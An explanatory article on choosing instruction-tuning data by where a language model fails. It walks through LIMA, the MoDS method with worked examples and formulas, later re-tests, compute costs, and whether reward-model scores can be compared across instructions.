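# Choosing fine-tuning data by where a language model already fails

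## Why would a model's failures show what to train it on?

Failure-driven data choice is a family of methods for fine-tuning large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have a model answer a large set of instructions and a second model grade the answers. They then train the first model on the instructions it answered badly, or on new examples aimed at the same weaknesses, hoping to improve it more with fewer examples. Researchers have published such methods since 2023, and developers have since used them to build full-scale models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes one as the last phase of instruction tuning for a model with 16 billion parameters.

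### From pretraining to instruction tuning

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Instella-MoE was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what someone asks. Given the line "Write a polite email asking my landlord to repair the boiler", it may write another request, as if continuing a list of writing exercises.

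Instruction tuning is the further training that fixes this. The data consists of instruction-response pairs: here, the request together with a finished email to the landlord. The email that comes with the dataset is the reference response, and the model in training is the target model. The usual training loss, which *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) sets out, is the negative log-likelihood of the response. For an instruction $x$ and a reference response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, a model with weights $\theta$ has the loss

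$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Lowering this number raises the probability that the model gives to the reference email, token by token. The calculation doesn't use any emails the model writes. Failure-driven methods usually start from those emails, so they need something to grade them.

A reward model can grade the email. People rank several emails, and the reward model is trained on those rankings, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes. After enough rankings, it can give any new email a numerical score. Developers can also use a judge model, a language model that they ask in words to grade the email, perhaps against the reference response or a list of criteria such as whether it mentions the boiler. A teacher model is a stronger model that writes training material, such as a new request about a leaking roof or a good email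 to go with it.

Developers usually instruction-tune a model first, then train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025) follows this order in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Failure-driven methods that use a reward model take one that is already trained and use it earlier, to choose the instruction-tuning data.

### The premise from LIMA

The case for choosing a few examples carefully owes most to one result. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, took a pretrained LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters and tuned it on exactly 1,000 pairs, about 750,000 tokens in all. They drew 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems. They found LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better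 in 43% of cases, and in 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. (Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. It agreed with the crowd workers 78% of the time, and the crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time.)

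Zhou and colleagues read this as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining. Tuning would then mostly teach the model which format to use with people, and a small set of good examples would be enough for that.

The idea that fine-tuning mainly teaches format holds up better for style than for maths. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA pairs and another on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school maths, and the maths copy solved 46.5%. When they tuned models on more maths examples, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling, and accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. The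 effect of tuning also depends on model size. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares models before and after tuning, giving each 20 attempts at a problem. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 did better on GSM8K without tuning (95.4% against 91.5%). With tuning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved from 29.0% to 67.2% on the harder Math-500 test, a gain that is hard to attribute to format alone.

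Part of the quarrel is over words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with something measurable. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, written $C(T_\delta)$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. If the program may also use a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity becomes $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, and the difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

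$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

On this reading, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks of practical interest need only a short program given a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest program's length exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built actual programs (fine-tuning data, small sets of changed weights, prompts) and measured their sizes, which gives an upper bound. In some cases 151 kilobytes were enough to adapt a model to strong performance. But models fresh from pretraining typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes before performance levelled off, and post-training, the stage that includes instruction tuning, cut that by several orders of magnitude. So even when pretraining supplies the ability to do a task, getting it out of the model can still take a good deal of work.

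### Do different models need different examples?

The definition also shows that the amount left to add depends on $\theta$, the particular model. *MoDS* (Du, Zong and Zhang, 2023), the fullest early statement of failure-driven selection, had already concluded from LIMA that models with different pretraining need different tuning data because their knowledge and abilities differ.

There is decent evidence that a model learns more from responses it already finds likely. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, kept a set of instructions fixed, collected several responses to each, and trained each target model on the responses to which it already gave the highest probability. Llama 3.1 8B tuned in this way averaged 2.7 points more on coding and maths tests than it did after tuning on responses from the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the strongest model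 that supplied responses. The gain for Mistral 7B was 3.6 points. This method is compatible with choosing data by a model's failures, because the failures are used to choose the questions and the probabilities are used to choose the answers to them.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-DPO* that an example too hard for a weak model may be just right for a stronger one. Working with models that handle images as well as text, they scored training examples by how much a single training step on a batch lowered the model's loss on each. Scores from the untouched target model led to better training sets than scores from a copy already tuned on 5% of the data, so even light tuning seems to change which examples suit a model. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) reports training Mistral 7B on examples selected using the gradients of Qwen3-4B, meaning the directions in which training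 would shift Qwen's weights. Mistral then solved 39.7% of GSM8K, against 42.7% after training on random examples. This was a single run, and the selection used gradients rather than failures, but the result is what one would expect if a model's own failures show what to train it on.

Other findings suggest, however, that models share many of their weaknesses. In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) found that small Llama and Qwen models lacked mostly the same maths skills, chiefly algebra and basic arithmetic. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training subsets ranked similarly on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and its 7-billion-parameter version, with a rank correlation of 0.82. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) tested image-reading models with errors placed in prompts rather than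 used for training. One model's stored mistakes helped models from other families, though a model's own mistakes remained the safest choice. Much of what a model fails at is therefore probably hard for models of its size. A developer who tests one model and trains a close relative may lose little, but switching to a different family is riskier.

### The necessity argument

Suppose a developer can train a model on only some of the available instructions. Du and colleagues propose ranking the instructions partly by necessity, which means how much that particular model needs each one. They judge this by how badly the model currently responds to the instruction.

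1. If the target model responds well to an instruction, it already has the ability that the instruction calls for, and training on that instruction adds little.
2. If it responds poorly, it lacks the ability.
3. Training on that instruction, with a good response attached, supplies the ability.
4. Therefore limited training effort belongs on the instructions with poor responses.

A model that already writes good emails to a landlord about a boiler does not need twenty more examples of letters to landlords. If it gets the arithmetic wrong when asked to split a gas bill between three tenants, it has what the literature calls a capability deficiency, or a weakness, and it should be trained on examples of splitting bills.

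The claim about wasted effort has some direct support. When He and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct again on the standard training problems for MATH, a set of competition questions, its score rose only from 44.0% to 44.8%. The same training lowered Qwen2.5 3B's score from 55.8% to 50.0%. They cite an explanation from earlier work that the loss is an average over examples, so once a model gets most of them right, the few it still gets wrong contribute little to each update.

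However, a good grade can be weak evidence of ability. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the maths answers of their two Llama models. GPT-4o chose the LIMA-tuned model's answers 84.4% of the time, although that model was right far less often. A failure-driven method with such a grader could miss the maths problems that the model needed to train on.

A poor response does not by itself show which ability a model lacks. In *CRAFT*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) list the wrong equation, an arithmetic slip, a skipped step and an answer without its units as possible causes of a low maths score. These call for different training data, but the score does not distinguish between them. The subject of a failed question can also be misleading. In one case from He and colleagues, a model handled the geometry of an ellipse problem correctly but went wrong in solving the final equation.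 A method that generated new questions by similarity produced another ellipse question, when the model needed practice with equations. Even the same question can give mixed results, since a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on another, so one bad answer does not show that the ability is absent. Yet Du and colleagues infer from one poor response that the model cannot handle "this type" of instruction, which assumes that someone knows what the type is.

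The argument also assumes that fine-tuning can supply a missing ability, which is hard to reconcile with LIMA's premise that pretraining provides almost everything and tuning only brings it out. If that premise is strictly true, a few more pairs cannot add an ability that pretraining didn't provide. The argument would then apply only where the model has the ability but fails to use it, and "missing" would be the wrong word. Raghavendra and colleagues' results leave more room for the argument, because reasoning did improve as they added examples. Even so, fine-tuning seems more likely to fix a habit of skipping steps than to teach a fact the model never saw, and it won't help if the reference response is wrong.

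### Older forms of the idea

The idea of focusing training on errors is much older than language models. Boosting trains a series of weak classifiers and combines them into a strong one. In AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997 in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, each round gives more weight to the examples that the previous classifier got wrong. Hard example mining is the equivalent in computer vision. In *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) ran a detector over every candidate region of an image but trained it only on the regions with the highest loss. Active learning deals with the cost of labels. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) had people label the documents the classifier was least certain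 about.

These methods carry over to instruction tuning with mixed results. In *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), the paper's own methods did significantly better than a baseline that picks the examples Llama 3 8B is most uncertain about. Sun and colleagues tested EL2N, a 2021 method that picks examples by the loss of a small trial model, and it narrowly beat their own method in one of six settings. The older work mostly dealt with classifiers, whose answers either match the label or don't. An instruction such as "write an email to my landlord" has countless good responses, so the newer methods depend heavily on reward models and judges.

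### Picking examples or writing them

Once developers know where a model fails, they can select examples from an existing dataset or have new ones written. Failure-driven selection means choosing existing training examples that the target model does badly on, or examples similar to those. Liu and colleagues do this for mathematics and code. Their model answers a set of test questions, a judge compares each answer with the reference response and writes an analysis of every error, and a larger model condenses the analyses into weighted search queries. These queries retrieve similar examples from a large pool, while the failed questions themselves are used only for diagnosis.

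Failure-driven synthesis means writing new examples aimed at a model's weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues grade a model against thousands of criteria, group the criteria by the ability they test, and generate 40 new prompts for each weak group, with a teacher model writing the responses. *A Survey on Data Synthesis and Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies using strong models to write data for weaker ones as distillation. In failure-driven synthesis, the weaker model's errors also determine what the stronger one writes about.

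He and colleagues use one diagnosis both to select existing problems and to generate new ones. A reward model identifies the questions that the target model finds difficult, and a teacher model lists the skills missing from its answers. One version of their method then samples existing MATH problems that exercise those skills. The other gives the teacher three such problems at a time as examples for writing new ones, and keeps a new problem only if at least two of the teacher's answers to it agree. Selection can address only the weaknesses that the existing problems cover. Synthesis avoids that limit, but it takes more compute and needs a teacher that can do what the target model cannot.

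## How does a reward model find the gaps, step by step?

MoDS (model-oriented data selection), a method that Du and colleagues published in 2023, uses one reward model for two jobs. The reward model first scores the reference responses, so that developers can drop poor examples. Later it scores the target model's own responses, and the low scores identify the instructions to train on. In the steps below, $x$ is an instruction, $y$ is its reference response and $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score.

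1. Score every reference response and keep the examples with $r(x, y) > \alpha$.
2. From the examples kept, pick a small seed set whose instructions differ as much as possible.
3. Fine-tune the raw pretrained model on the seed set. This gives the initial model.
4. Have the initial model write its own response $\hat{y}$ to every instruction kept in step 1.
5. Score those responses with the same reward model and collect the instructions with $r(x, \hat{y}) < \beta$.
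6. Thin that collection to a varied subset, which Du and colleagues call the augmented dataset.
7. Merge the augmented set with the seed set and fine-tune the raw pretrained model on the result.

The developer chooses the thresholds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and the sizes of the two sets. The table shows how the procedure handles five invented examples, with both thresholds at 0 and room for two examples in the seed set.

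| | Instruction | Reference score | Position | Review score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Email a landlord about a broken boiler | 3.1 | 0 | 2.9 | Seed set |
| B | Email a landlord about a leaking roof | 2.6 | 1 | 2.4 | Left out |
| C | Split a gas bill between three tenants, one of them away for half the month | 1.2 | 5 | −1.7 | Augmented set |
| D | Split a water bill equally between four tenants | 0.8 | 7 | 0.3 | Seed set |
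| E | Work out 15% of £80 (reference response: "£15") | −2.2 | – | – | Dropped in step 1 |

### Scoring the reference responses

Du and colleagues use a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. It has 435 million parameters, about a sixteenth as many as the target model in their experiments. Its scores have no fixed maximum or minimum. A sensible one-sentence definition of economics, taken from the training data, scored 6.44. Another response in the data gave 11 as the value of 2³ + 3², which is 17, and scored −3.09. A third instruction asked for a task to be assigned to the design team, and the response only reported that the team now had it. That response scored −0.006, so a threshold of 0 only narrowly excludes it.

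Example E drops out here because its reference response is wrong (15% of £80 is £12). Its instruction drops out too, so the developer doesn't find out in step 4 whether the target model can do percentages. MoDS can only find gaps in areas where the dataset already has a response that the reward model rates highly.

### Picking the seed set

The target model is first tuned on a seed set so that it answers instructions. Without this tuning, it would rarely do so. Nearly all of its responses would score badly, and the scores would be little help in finding what else it lacks.

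Du and colleagues want this set to cover many kinds of instruction. They use BERT, an older language model, to turn each instruction into a list of numbers. Each instruction then becomes a point in space, and similar instructions usually end up close together. To pick points that lie far apart they use k-center greedy selection, which Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, had used to choose images for people to label. If $S$ is the set chosen so far and $\Delta$ is the distance between two points, the next pick is

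$$u = \arg\max_{i \notin S} \; \min_{j \in S} \; \Delta(x_i, x_j).$$

For each instruction outside $S$, the rule finds the distance to the nearest instruction in $S$. It then adds the instruction with the greatest such distance to $S$. According to *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025), selection usually starts from a random point.

In the table, a single position stands in for the hundreds of numbers that BERT produces. Suppose selection starts from A, at position 0. B is 1 away, C is 5 away and D is 7 away, so D, the farthest, joins the seed set. If there were room for another, C would go in next, because it is 2 away from its nearest chosen neighbour, D, while B is only 1 away from A. B would come last, since an email about a roof adds little variety to a set that already has one about a boiler.

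The aim is to leave no instruction far from a chosen one. Finding the best possible set is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large dataset. But the greedy rule keeps the largest distance from any instruction to its nearest chosen one within twice the smallest achievable, a guarantee that Sener and Savarese cite. They proved that this distance limits how far a network's average loss on the whole dataset can differ from its loss on the chosen examples. Their proof is for convolutional networks, which handle images, and assumes that the network makes no errors on the chosen examples, so for language models the rule is only a plausible heuristic.

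Sener and Savarese measured distances using the network they were training. MoDS uses BERT, whose distances are the same for every target model, so two developers with different models but the same dataset and starting point would get the same seed set. MoDS begins to adapt to the target model only when that model starts answering.

The rule also tends to select bizarre instructions, because they are far from everything else. Sener and Savarese recognised this weakness and built a version that can ignore a few outliers, but MoDS uses the plain rule. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) also criticises k-center for often selecting isolated examples.

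Evidence on whether the rule helps is mixed. Du and colleagues tuned one model on 1,000 examples chosen by k-center from their filtered data and another on 1,000 random examples from the same data, and judged the k-center model "much better". *Diversify and Conquer* (2024) reports the opposite for models tuned on 10,000 examples from a set of 196,000, with an average score across six benchmarks of 42.7 for k-center and 43.8 for random choice. The quality filter may explain part of the difference, since it would have removed many of the strangest examples before k-center could pick them. Du and colleagues also relied on chatbot judges, while *Diversify and Conquer* used standard benchmarks.

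### From failures to a training set

The initial model has had very little fine-tuning when it starts answering. In the smaller of their two main experiments, Du and colleagues trained it on 500 examples for three passes in batches of 128, which comes to about 12 weight updates. The training command in their released code uses batches of 512, which would mean even fewer updates. Raghavendra and colleagues' maths experiments suggest that 500 examples may be enough to teach the format, but a model this lightly tuned will probably fail some instructions that it could have handled after a few hundred more examples of almost any kind.

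In the table, the initial model does well on both emails and passably on the water bill. It fails on the gas bill, perhaps because it ignores the tenant's absence and divides by three. Example B, with a review score of 2.4, stays out of the training set because the model can already write that sort of email. Example C scores −1.7, so it goes into the training set.

The two thresholds work together. Every instruction that reaches the augmented set has a reference response above $\alpha$ and a response from the initial model below $\beta$, so

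$$r(x, y) - r(x, \hat{y}) > \alpha - \beta.$$

With both thresholds at 0, the reward model always scores the reference response higher than the language model's own response, and with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, the gap is more than 2 points. The first filter therefore prevents training on a response that scores lower than the language model's own. Fixed thresholds still count a score of −1 as equally bad for a sum and a poem, although scores for different instructions may not be comparable.

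With only one failure, there is nothing to thin. In a real run, thousands of instructions may fall below $\beta$, and many will be similar. In Sener and Savarese's tests, one method chose images in proportion to the current network's true loss on them. Even with this exact measure of where the network was failing, the method did worse than random choice, probably because the images it chose were too alike. Du and colleagues thin the failures with the same k-center rule, but the steps listed with their released code merge the failures with the seed set without thinning them first. A developer who followed those steps exactly would have to control the size of the final set through $\beta$.

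The final training set in the example is A, C and D. Step 7 starts again from the raw pretrained model, so the initial model serves only to locate the failures.

### The results in 2023

Du and colleagues ran their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, a model that newer ones have long since overtaken. They selected from two collections:

- Alpaca has 52,002 examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated them, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning*, which two of the MoDS authors co-wrote. (The MoDS paper itself credits ChatGPT.)
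- The mixture has 214,526 examples and combines Alpaca with five other sets, including LIMA and a collection of medical, legal and financial questions and answers.

They set both thresholds to 0 for Alpaca. For the mixture, they used stricter values, $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = -1.0$, and did not test others.

To compare two models, the researchers had both answer 1,030 prompts from five test sets and asked a chatbot, GPT-4 or ChatGPT, to score each answer from 1 to 10 for relevance and accuracy. The chatbot scored each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. A model won a prompt if it scored higher both times, or higher once and equal once. If each model scored higher once, the prompt counted as a tie.

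On Alpaca, a model tuned on 1,000 selected examples (500 seed and 500 augmented) beat one tuned on all 52,002. Du and colleagues also tested 2,000 examples, split equally, and a rival "self-guided" method, which picks examples where the instruction does little to help the model predict the reference response. It selected about 2,600. Adding up their results across the five test sets, with GPT-4 as the judge, gives these totals against the model tuned on all of Alpaca:

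| Method | Examples | Wins | Ties | Losses | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoDS | 1,000 | 589 | 255 | 186 | 1.39 |
| Self-guided | about 2,600 | 618 | 238 | 174 | 1.43 |
| MoDS | 2,000 | 644 | 235 | 151 | 1.48 |

The winning score is a measure that Du and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper:

$$\text{winning score} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{all prompts}} + 1.$$

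A score of 1 means the two models won equally often, and 2 would mean the model trained on the smaller set won every time. For MoDS with 1,000 examples, the score is $(589 - 186)/1030 + 1 \approx 1.39$.

All three subsets clearly beat the full dataset, but the order among them is much less certain. If the prompts are independent, each winning score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the 0.04 gap between the self-guided method and the smaller MoDS set could easily be chance. The larger MoDS set's lead of about 0.05 over the self-guided method is suggestive at best. This rough calculation ignores variation between training runs, and the paper gives no error bars. Du and colleagues call the smaller MoDS set "comparable" to the self-guided one on four of the five test sets. On one of those, Koala, the self-guided model won 112 prompts and lost 24, while the MoDS model won 99 and lost 33.

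Du and colleagues used 1,000 seed and 3,000 augmented examples from the mixture, less than 2% of its 214,526 examples. They report that the resulting model did significantly better than one tuned on the full mixture.

Neither result shows that failures are the right thing to train on. Full Alpaca contains errors, such as the example that gives 2³ + 3² as 11, so any small set of well-rated examples might do better. LIMA had already done well with a small set chosen without testing the model for weaknesses.

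### Did the failures make the difference?

Du and colleagues ran a more direct test with an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. They used k-center alone to pick 4,000 examples from the filtered mixture, tuned a model on them, and compared it with the MoDS model, which was tuned on 1,000 seed examples and 3,000 failures. Both started from the same raw model, with the same quality filter and number of examples. The MoDS model did much better, and they concluded that the 3,000 added examples had filled gaps in the model's abilities.

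This is the best evidence in the paper for using failures, but the 4,000 seed examples are not a random baseline. The natural control would be the same 1,000 seed examples plus 3,000 drawn at random from the filtered pool. If those did just as well, the gain would have nothing to do with failure. That could happen if k-center finds the useful variety in its first 1,000 picks and mostly collects oddities after that. Restricting the second round to failures would then help only by leaving k-center fewer oddities to choose from. *Diversify and Conquer* found that k-center did worse than random choice, so this concern has some empirical support.

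The failures may also differ from the other examples in ways that affect a judge's ratings, such as the length of their reference responses. Chatbot judges often rate longer answers higher, so a test with checkable answers would have helped.

Du and colleagues also varied the size of the augmented set for the mixture, with ChatGPT as the judge. The winning score rose as they added examples the model had failed on, but improved little beyond 3,000. They concluded that 3,000 examples were enough to make up for the model's shortcomings. But the total amount of training data also grew, so the rise could come from adding examples of any kind. The plateau could also mean that fine-tuning cannot fix the remaining failures, or that ChatGPT cannot detect further improvement. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen examples would show whether adding failures raises the score faster or further.

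### A re-test in 2026

*MADS* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own selection method with seven others, including MoDS. It selected 15% of the 52,002 examples in Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4, or about 7,800 examples. It scored the results on six benchmarks instead of using the chatbot judge. The benchmarks covered subjects such as general knowledge, school maths and coding, and the paper averaged the percentage change on each relative to training on the full dataset.

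On average, MoDS scored 0.27% below the full dataset for Llama 2 7B and 1.57% below it for Llama 3 8B, but the differences on some tests were much larger. On the school maths test, the Llama 3 model tuned on the MoDS selection solved 61.25% of problems, more than with any other method and up from 57.92% with the full dataset. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, its score fell from 65.24 to 58.07. Without that test, its average would have been slightly above the full dataset's. The self-guided method did worse than MoDS for both models, losing more than 5% each time, although it had slightly outperformed the 1,000-example MoDS set in 2023.

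Bai and colleagues also drew a random set for Llama 2, matching the spread of instruction lengths in their own method's selection, which favours longer instructions. This set beat the full dataset by 2.28%, more than MoDS did, even though it was chosen without any information about what the model could do. About two-thirds of the gap between this set and MoDS again comes from TruthfulQA. Rivals' re-tests also deserve some caution, since people naturally tune their own method with more care. Even so, MoDS no longer had the large advantage it showed in 2023. Better reference responses are one likely reason. When GPT-4 has written every response, the first filter has fewer bad examples to remove, and training on the full dataset becomes harder to beat.

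### What the procedure costs

Training on 1,000 examples is cheap, but finding them is not. MoDS needs an extra fine-tuning run for the initial model, a written response to every instruction that passes the first filter, and two rounds of scoring. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, argue that developers should count selection and training against the same budget $K$:

$$C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{x \in D} C_{\text{select}}(x) \le K.$$

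The training cost depends only on the chosen examples $S$, but the selection cost covers the whole dataset $D$.

This rough breakdown of the compute used in the Alpaca experiment takes one forward pass of the 7-billion-parameter model over one example as its unit. Yin and Rush estimate that computing gradients requires about three units per example, so three rounds of training require about 9.

| Step | Calculation | Units |
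|---|---|---|
| Tune the initial model | 500 × 9 | 4,500 |
| Answer the instructions | at most 52,002 × 1 | 52,000 |
| Score references and answers | at most 2 × 52,002 × 0.06 | 6,500 |
| Tune the final model | 1,000 × 9 | 9,000 |
| Total for MoDS | | 72,000 |
| Train on all of Alpaca | 52,002 × 9 | 468,000 |

If the model's answers are about as long as the reference responses, MoDS takes about 15% of the computation of training on the full dataset. But tuning on 1,000 random examples takes only 9,000 units, an eighth of what MoDS takes. With the same 72,000 units as MoDS, a developer could tune on 8,000 random examples. Du and colleagues did not compare MoDS with that alternative.

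Selection can take much longer than you would expect from the count, because a model has to write its answers one token at a time. When Bai and colleagues ran each method's official code on a single Nvidia A800, a data-centre chip, MoDS took 87 hours and 25 minutes to select from Alpaca-GPT4, or about six seconds per instruction in the dataset. The self-guided method took 1 hour and 11 minutes, since it only reads responses that already exist. Much of the difference may come from the code, as some of the methods process examples in parallel and others don't. Software that generates many answers at once should cut the time considerably.

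Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that the selection methods that need more computing were almost never the best use of a fixed computing budget. Selecting by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text, was worthwhile only when the model being trained was about five times the size of the model doing the selecting. For gradient-based methods, it had to be ten times the size. They were choosing data for specific tasks and did not test methods that use a reward model, but their results raise a concern about MoDS, which runs the full-size target model to find its failures. A developer could save money by having a smaller model from the same family answer the instructions instead, but would have to assume that the two models share most of their weaknesses.

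The computation required also grows with the dataset, even if the number of examples selected stays the same. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested various methods by having them pick 10,000 examples from 200,000 and then from 5.8 million. Most methods did no better with the larger pool. A developer with millions of instructions could therefore draw a random sample first and have the initial model answer only the instructions in that sample.

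## What does a low review score actually show?

A low review score suggests that the target model answered badly, but it can have other causes. The instruction may be of a kind that scores low whatever the response. The target model may have happened to write a worse response than usual, or the reward model may penalize something harmless, such as brevity. Some bad responses also score well, and a method like MoDS misses those.

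### Comparing scores across instructions

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same instruction, with a record of which response people preferred. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

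$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. For each pair, training lowers the loss

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\, y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\, y_{\text{chosen}})}\right).$$

Both expressions contain only the difference between two scores for the same instruction. Suppose that every score for instruction $x$ goes up by some amount $c(x)$. Then

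$$[r(x, y_1) + c(x)] - [r(x, y_2) + c(x)] = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2),$$

so the predicted preference and the loss stay exactly the same. The training data therefore cannot show which value of $c(x)$ is right, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that collecting more comparisons would not help.

A reward model might score two emails to a landlord 2.9 and 1.9. Another model that scored them −0.1 and −1.1 would fit the training data equally well, because the first email still leads by 1 point. The choice of model still matters for any method with a single cut-off. With a cut-off of $\beta = 0$, neither email counts as a failure under the first model, and both do under the second.

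In practice the constants are not arbitrary, because the same network scores every instruction. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled four responses to each of 378 instructions. People had rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They kept the 30% of responses that a reward model scored highest, regardless of instruction. Across six reward models, the kept responses had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice and 3.73 for a perfect one. So a single cut-off achieved roughly half of the possible gain over random choice.

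The cut-off did not carry over well to other data. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set it to keep 30% of one half of the dataset, it kept 26% to 35% of the other half for five of the six reward models, but 46% to 60% of a related dataset. Responses to longer instructions also scored lower with every released reward model they tested, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although people rated them about as helpful as responses to shorter ones. A fixed $\beta$ would therefore pick some instructions just because they are long.

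### What the two thresholds repair

MoDS has some protection against this problem because it scores two responses to each instruction. Its thresholds ensure that the two scores differ by more than $\alpha - \beta$ for every instruction it picks, and $c(x)$ cancels out of that difference. With the stricter thresholds of 1.0 and −1.0, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the reference response more than 88% of the time. With both thresholds at 0, the predicted rate only has to be above 50%, so the reference response may be barely better.

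But MoDS also leaves out many instructions whose gap is large enough, because each score has to fall on the right side of its own threshold. The four invented cases below use thresholds of 1.0 and −1.0.

| Reference score | Model's own score | Gap | Predicted preference for the reference | Picked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −1.1 | 2.3 | 91% | Yes |
| 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 97% | No, own score is above $\beta$ |
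| 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 | 97% | Yes |
| 0.9 | −4.0 | 4.9 | 99% | No, reference score is below $\alpha$ |

The pair 5.0 and 1.5 has a larger gap than 1.2 and −1.1, yet MoDS leaves it out. Subtracting 3 from both scores gives 2.0 and −1.5, which MoDS picks, although nothing in the training data distinguishes the new scores from the old ones. MoDS picks an instruction with gap $g$ when the constant subtracted from both scores falls within a range $g - (\alpha - \beta)$ wide. That range is 1.5 points for a gap of 3.5 and only 0.3 for a gap of 2.3. Instructions with large gaps therefore have a better chance of being picked, but the choice still depends partly on luck.

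The obvious remedy is to rank instructions by the gap between the two scores. This requires no extra scoring, since MoDS already computes both. A developer would still want to check the reference response, because the gap can be large when the model's response is terrible and the reference is only mediocre.

Removing the constants made selection worse in one study. For each instruction, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the average score of some separately generated responses from the scores for that instruction. The responses they then selected had lower ratings with all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The same happened when Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 did the scoring. Some instructions really did have better responses than others, and the subtraction discarded that information. But Modrzejewski and Radzikowski were looking for good responses, whereas necessity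 depends on how much better the reference response is than what the model writes now. The gap seems the better measure of necessity, though neither they nor Du and colleagues tested it for choosing failures.

The scores can also be made comparable when training the reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match the average human rating for each instruction as well as the differences between responses. Responses selected with their 1.7-billion-parameter model were rated 0.12 points higher than those selected with a model trained without the averages, even though it ranked responses to the same instruction slightly less accurately (75.3% correct against 76.1%). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the two responses in a comparison need not answer the same instruction. Comparisons across instructions would fix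 the constants relative to each other, though people may find it hard to say whether an email to a landlord is better than a correctly split gas bill.

### How often reward models are right

The reward model in MoDS was not very accurate even on the task it learned. The model card for OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large v2* gives its accuracy at predicting which of two responses people preferred, where guessing would get 50%:

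- 61.6% for answers to questions in the WebGPT dataset
- 71.5% for summaries
- 69.3% for Anthropic's human feedback data
- 99.9% for a synthetic dataset, where OpenAssistant warns that some surface pattern probably gives the answer away.

People also disagree with each other, as LIMA's crowd workers did, so no model should be expected to score 100% on the human comparisons. Still, low scores from a model that is wrong on about a third of such pairs are weak evidence that a language model lacks an ability.

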